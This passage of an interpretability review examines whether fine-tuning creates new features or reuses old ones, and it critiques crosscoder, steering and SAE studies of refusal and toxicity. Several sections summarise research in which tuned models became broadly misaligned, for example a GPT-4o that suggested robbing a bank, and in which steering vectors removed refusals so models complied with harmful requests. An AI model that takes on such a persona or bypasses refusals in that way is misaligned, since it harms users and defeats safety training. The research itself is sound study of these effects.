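The random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so a steering result without this baseline can make a direction look more important than it is. Beating the baseline also doesn't show that the direction is the only one that works. When Luo and colleagues pooled all the baselines, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect.

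The third kind is the hardest to beat because it is built the same way as the real vector. But swapping labels often produced nearly the same direction as the real vector. All four directions that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so their success is weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the result. Their detailed comparison covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

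A steering vector can also have the intended effect for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen and a DeepSeek model on new questions and scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right, as if the vector made the model oppose the user in general. However, when people judged freely written answers, DeepSeek corrected mistaken users more often without contradicting correct ones. A direction's name therefore needs testing on prompts where its supposed meaning and simpler explanations lead to different answers.

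When steering with a latent from a model comparison, the minimum baseline is steering with random directions. A stricter baseline uses other latents from the same dictionary, preferably scaled to cause the same KL divergence on neutral text. Some of these should be shared latents that are active on the same prompts. If a shared latent for dangerous requests causes as many refusals as a chat-only one, the steering result is no evidence that the effect depends on the latent being chat-only. Reversing the vector is another useful check, because it should reduce the behaviour.

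### When the outputs already show the change

Many changes are visible in the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues compared two automatic methods for finding them, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The first uses a language model to describe how each pair of answers differs, then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. The second feeds both sets of answers to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds the SAE latents that are active more often on one set. This SAE is applied only to the text of the answers, so the study doesn't show how well crosscoders or difference SAEs would do.

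| Models compared | Change | Language model | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before and after tuning on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Found | Found |
| The same | Average answer falls from 496 to 68 tokens | Found | Missed |
| Gemma before and after tuning to assume a female user | The assumption | Missed | Missed |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answers with tables rise from 0.7% to 13.9% | Found | Found |
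| The same | Answers with equations rise from 5.2% to 11.1% | Only hinted at | Found |

Another language model checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. The two methods performed about equally well overall, but the method without an SAE usually gave more general descriptions. For the Gemini models, it reported an increase in tables, while the SAE method reported an increase in the characters used to draw them. A researcher would have little reason to start with an SAE for a change like this.

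Comparing outputs can miss a change, as it did with the Gemma model. The model did assume a female user when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Even on those, each version of the model made it less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the change, though they did not test this. ADL outperformed agents that could only chat with the models, which supports the idea, at least for narrow tuning.

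Researchers can sometimes make a rare change visible by exaggerating it. Anthropic did this by sampling from the adjusted logits

tuned + α (tuned − earlier)

where "earlier" means the logits of an earlier model. Suppose the earlier model is equally likely to mention or not mention that it is being tested, and tuning raises the logit for mentioning it by 1. The probability rises from 50% to 73%, and setting α to 1 raises it further to 88%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this made mentions of testing more frequent and often earlier. It also made the model blunter, so a researcher still has to check how common an exaggerated behaviour is in the real model.

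Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, using the KL divergence divided by a measure of both models' uncertainty. Most of the differences concerned formatting, such as the symbols around equations or the style of headings. The 59% in the patching experiment may include many such changes, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish using a different heading from helping with a dangerous request. Someone studying refusals should also count the patched model's refusals.

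When outputs show that a tuned model refuses more often, an internal method can help explain why. If the cause is a harmful-request concept whose activation rose from 1 to 5, returning it to 1 on dangerous requests should make the tuned model comply more often. The model should also comply more often when requests are worded to keep the activation low. If neither happens, the difference in activations may be real, but it does not explain the refusals.

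## Did tuning create a feature or change the use of an old one?

Suppose a refusal latent has passed the controls, and switching it off makes the tuned model refuse less often. Tuning could still have produced this latent in any of five ways:

1. It created a direction that the base model never used.
2. It strengthened a direction that the base model already used on the same texts.
3. It rotated an old concept into a different direction.
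4. It let new inputs trigger an old direction.
5. It left the direction alone but changed what later layers do with it.

Only a new direction would justify saying that tuning created the feature.

### Five outcomes and one label

Suppose the tuned model has the activation (0, 5) on dangerous requests and also on texts in which someone refuses. The table gives the base model's activations for each outcome. The last two columns show how an ideal crosscoder and Latent Scaling would describe the latent that is active on dangerous requests:

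| What tuning did | Base model, dangerous request | Base model, someone refuses | Relative decoder norm | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created a direction | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Strengthened a direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rotated a concept | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.5 or 1 | 0 |
| Added a trigger | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| Changed later layers | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0.5 | 1 |

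A crosscoder can represent the rotated concept with a single latent, which has a score of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0. It can also use a separate latent for each model, and the tuned model's latent then has a score of 1.

Four of the five outcomes can therefore get the label "chat-only". Latent Scaling gives one of them, the strengthened direction, a ratio slightly above 0, and gives the other three a ratio of 0.

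How a change in later layers is labeled depends on which layer the crosscoder is trained on. Both models have the same activation, (0, 5), at the original crosscoder's layer, so the latent counts as shared. But if the tuned model's next layer responds to (0, 5) by adding a refusal signal and the base model's does not, a crosscoder trained one layer later could label that signal chat-only.

Critics and defenders of crosscoders agree that the method can't settle such cases. Minder and colleagues, who defend the BatchTopK version, call the problem an open challenge. Barez and colleagues advise treating every feature that seems to exist in only one model as a hypothesis. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who work at the company that introduced crosscoders, leave open whether the latents reflect differences in how the models process information or only in how they represent it.

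Other tests can separate some of the outcomes. Measuring the base model's activations along (0, 1) on many kinds of text could show that the base model already used this direction and that tuning changed what triggers it. A classifier that predicts the latent's activity from the base model's activations could show that the base model represented the same concept along a different direction, although the classifier might also succeed by combining simpler concepts. Feeding the same activation into both models' later layers would show whether those layers respond differently. None of these tests can prove that a direction is new, because the base model might use it on text that nobody tried.

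### Small models that kept their old abilities

Early evidence that tuning reuses old features came from small models whose abilities the researchers had chosen. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a transformer to count letters in strings, nearly always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1. The researchers call a small addition like this a wrapper.

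Researchers used a low learning rate to fine-tune a model that counted a's to count b's instead. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from the tuned model restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also still read the number of a's from the activations. Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

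Fine-tuning at the higher of the two learning rates tested preserved the old ability less well in some models, making the number of a's harder to read from them. Some models also got better at counting b without the shortcut. Whether tuning reuses an old ability therefore depends partly on the data and the learning rate.

A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Four of the six fine-tuned models had never really lost the habit, since 31% to 69% of their stories still had twists. The other two wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same share as the control, so they give the fairest comparison:

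| Retraining steps | Two fine-tuned models | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned twists faster, which suggests they had kept part of the ability. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/16, rounded, so each may come from only about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps could be due to chance.

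### Toxic language with fewer triggers

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), preference training made an existing feature activate less often. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, a small early language model from OpenAI, to prefer ordinary text to toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

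An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient depends on how well the residual stream matches another fixed vector, called the key. Lee and colleagues found output vectors that promote insults and swear words. Preference training hardly changed these vectors or their keys. Every set of parameters the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the keys.

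For example, if the key is (1, 0) and the residual stream is (3, 1), their match is 3. If tuning moves the residual stream to (0.3, 1), the match falls to 0.3 and the toxic vector contributes very little. Multiplying the key by 10 restores the match to 3. The researchers multiplied seven keys by 10, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458 with almost no effect on the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

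The unchanged weights are strong evidence that preference training left the toxic vectors in place. The return to almost exactly the original score is weaker evidence, because amplifying vectors that promote swear words would probably make any model more toxic. The training setup also favoured reuse, because the preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's own most likely continuation and the model only had to keep doing what it usually did.

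The change Lee and colleagues found was spread over many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues could undo the one they studied by removing a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference arises because part of preference training penalises large departures from the original model.

### Refusal before chat tuning

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* suggested that tuning might replace old representations of dialogue with new ones. For refusal, *Base LLMs refuse too*, another 2024 post, supports the idea that tuning reuses what the base model already has. It reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

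The post builds on earlier work that found a single refusal direction in chat models. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusal in the base and chat versions. A vector taken from the chat model's activations could both cause and prevent refusals in a base model. Preventing refusals is the more informative result because it suggests the base model already used something along that direction to refuse.

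Meta's LLaMA 1 7B was an exception, with evidence that tuning did not simply reinforce an existing mechanism. Its training data predates November 2022, so it can't contain answers written by ChatGPT, which may have taught newer base models to refuse. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* also pointed out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 had been trained on unfiltered web text. The results therefore show that chat tuning did not create refusal in these two models, but earlier training on curated text might have.

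A shared direction might also explain only part of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions, each producing a different style of refusal. Even if one direction comes from the base model, tuning could have created another.

### A toxic persona from pretraining

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on base models usually work on the chat versions. This suggests that most directions remain after tuning, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss a new direction.

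In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE in this way to study emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. They tuned versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health or car maintenance. One version tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Versions tuned on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned, so the wrong answers were responsible.

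The researchers searched for the cause in three steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.
2. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after tuning, using 44 prompts that can reveal misalignment. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most across nine misaligned models.
3. They steered with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

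The strongest latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the tuned models. The increase in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Most of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction.

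Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Making a bad character more active raises the probability of wrong advice about cars and also brings out the character's other habits. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the standard version, so the loss of safety training does not fully explain the misbehaviour.

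However, their method could find only old directions, because the SAE had learned all its directions before the bad advice was introduced. Any new direction would have ended up in the reconstruction error. The ten latents are therefore good evidence that old features contribute to misalignment, but they don't show that old features explain all of it. None of the tuned models had the same pattern of misbehaviour as a model steered with one latent.

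Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the SAE. The researchers trained reasoning models by giving wrong answers higher scores, and many of them also became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than an example answer, so the models probably used representations they already had. Some mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model that had been tuned on insecure code. This easy reversal fits the idea that tuning had only made an old feature more active, but a shallow new feature might be just as easy to suppress.

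The measurements also don't distinguish two kinds of reuse. The latent's average activity over 44 prompts rises if it becomes stronger where it was already active or if new prompts trigger it. Comparing its activity prompt by prompt would separate the two.

A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a comparison designed to cancel changes that come only from tuning on a particular subject. For each subject, the candidates are the 200 latents that increase most and the 200 that decrease most. The researchers then select from these by hand, prioritizing latents whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxicity or mockery. This is a reasonable way to find the expected features, but it makes the final list weak evidence that such features dominate the change.

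### Steering a model before it is tuned

Tests of Delta-Crosscoder, the crosscoder that gives extra weight to activation differences, on planted behaviours seem to offer further evidence that tuning reuses old features. Kassem and colleagues steered the original model with latents found by comparing it with its fine-tuned version. One latent made the original model misaligned. Another made it refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when subtracted. The researchers conclude that the misalignment direction is a capability the original model had but normally did not use.

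The results for false facts show why this conclusion needs more support. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly answered no, but with steering it answered yes. Steering also made it agree with a false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas. The original model rejected both claims before steering, so its agreement under steering can't show that it already held these beliefs.

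Such steering works because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the later layers' computation intact. Suppose the later layers of both models trigger a refusal whenever the second number in the activation is above 3. The original model's earlier layers never produce more than 0 there, but tuning makes them produce 5. Adding (0, 5) to the original model's activation makes it refuse, because its later layers could already respond to that direction even though its earlier layers never produced it.

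The steering vectors may also differ from the directions the original model uses, because a latent's base and tuned vectors in Delta-Crosscoder usually pointed in quite different directions. Steering the original model with the latent tied to a planted preference for cats made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. This suggests that steering activated a broader concept the model already had, and that tuning added the specific preference.

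To show that a base model already used a direction, researchers also need to show that the direction is active in the unsteered model on relevant text and that removing it weakens the behaviour. The refusal experiments come closer to this standard because the base models sometimes refused without steering, and the researchers could prevent those refusals. This test isn't possible for a behaviour that the base model never shows.

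### Candidates for new features in Gemma

The best candidates for new features come from the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues found chat-only latents with much more specific triggers than a general refusal direction:

| Latent is active when | Example |
|---|---|
| The user asks for harmful instructions | No scores compared here |
| The user expresses a stereotype | 48 for a hostile remark about French people, 0 for a question about building a bomb |
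| The user states something false | No scores compared here |
| The user asks about the model's own experiences | 57 for "When were you scared?", 16 for "When are people scared?" |

Other latents respond to missing information in the user's message, to requests for a summary, and to the length of answer the user wants. A chat assistant has to detect all of these, but detecting them is less useful for a program that only continues web text, so it is plausible that tuning created some of these latents.

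The evidence for these latents is also stronger than it was for the chat-only latents of 2024. Nearly all the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed Latent Scaling, and adding the most chat-specific ones to the base model's activations moved its predictions towards the chat model's. But these results show only that the base model does not use the same direction in the same places.

The chat template makes new triggers especially likely. Many chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers between turns, which the base model has rarely or never seen. Suppose the base model represents a stereotype on the words that express it, and the chat model copies that information to the marker before its reply. A latent that is active on the marker would look new even if the base model already used the same direction. To test this, researchers could measure the base model's activations along that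 direction on the words of the message, and on stories or forum posts in which people object to stereotypes.

Even if all the latents with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2 are new, they make up only about 0.4% of the dictionary. However, the crosscoder may have missed some new concepts.

Safety tuning added output directions to matrices in small artificial-language models. It is similarly unclear whether these directions were new to the models, since other parts might already have used them.

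### The percentages for SimPO

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) appears to measure how much preference training changes safety features in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. It examines the instruction-tuned version after further training with SimPO, a preference-based fine-tuning method. The paper reports that SimPO increased safety features by 32.8% and instruction following by 151.7%, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%.

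The researchers followed good practice by using BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 latents and checking the results with Latent Scaling. But in the most direct comparison, between the instruction-tuned model and its SimPO version, they found no latents unique to either. Most latents had a relative decoder norm between 0.3 and 0.6, so the SimPO model's vector was between 40% shorter and 25% longer than the instruction-tuned model's. This fits changes in the strength of old features better than the creation of new ones, although BatchTopK could have missed rare changes.

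Boughorbel and colleagues then trained two more crosscoders, one to compare the pretrained model with the instruction-tuned model and the other to compare the pretrained model with the SimPO model. They found 113 latents unique to the instruction-tuned model and 92 unique to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into categories. The percentages compare each category's share of one list with its share of the other.

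The paper gives shares and not counts, but the shares fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the totals it reports. The counts below follow from those shares:

| Category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Languages | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
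| The model's descriptions of itself | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The SimPO list has only one more safety latent, and most of the reported 32.8% increase in safety comes from that list being shorter. If both lists had contained 18 safety latents, the share would still have risen from 16.1% to 20.2%, an increase of about 26%. The number of latents for format and structure fell from 12 to 10, but the paper reports an increase because the whole list shrank proportionally more.

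These differences could also easily be due to chance. The safety shares differ by 5.3 percentage points, but the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points if the latents are treated as independent samples. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain quite different latents. The researchers report no repeated runs. Training the crosscoder for the instruction-tuned model a second time would show how much the categories change when the models stay the same.

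The labels add more uncertainty. A latent labelled "hallucination detection" is active on certain texts, but that doesn't show the model uses it to detect hallucinations. Boughorbel and colleagues report no tests of the labels on new text and no steering or patching. They acknowledge that they can't establish a causal link between the latents and the model's performance, yet they use the percentages to explain changes in its scores on a public ranking of chatbots.

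The percentages can describe how the labels are distributed in two particular lists. They don't show that SimPO made safety mechanisms a third stronger, that the model refuses a third more requests, or that tuning created new safety concepts. The same problem affects the paper's comparison with another preference method, direct preference optimization, where the share of safety latents fell by 9%, or 16 latents instead of 18.

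### What holds for which models

The strongest conclusion about safety is that chat tuning reinforced a refusal mechanism already present in the base models of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This conclusion does not extend to LLaMA 1 7B. There is good evidence that preference training in GPT-2 medium reduced the triggers for toxic language without removing the vectors that produce it. The GPT-4o results also favour reuse of existing features, but they concern training that made the model misaligned, which may not work like safety training in reverse.

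The Gemma 2 2B latents don't contradict these findings. Tuning could create a new feature that detects stereotypes and connect it to a refusal direction the base model already had, giving that direction a new trigger. Switching off the detector in the chat model and measuring activity along the refusal direction would test this connection.

There is less evidence about instruction tuning. It clearly changes how Gemma 2 2B handles chat markers, questions about the model itself and the form of an answer, but nobody has shown that the features involved are absent from the base model on all kinds of text. The available studies are not enough to conclude that instruction tuning only reuses old features, or to estimate reliably how many new ones it adds.
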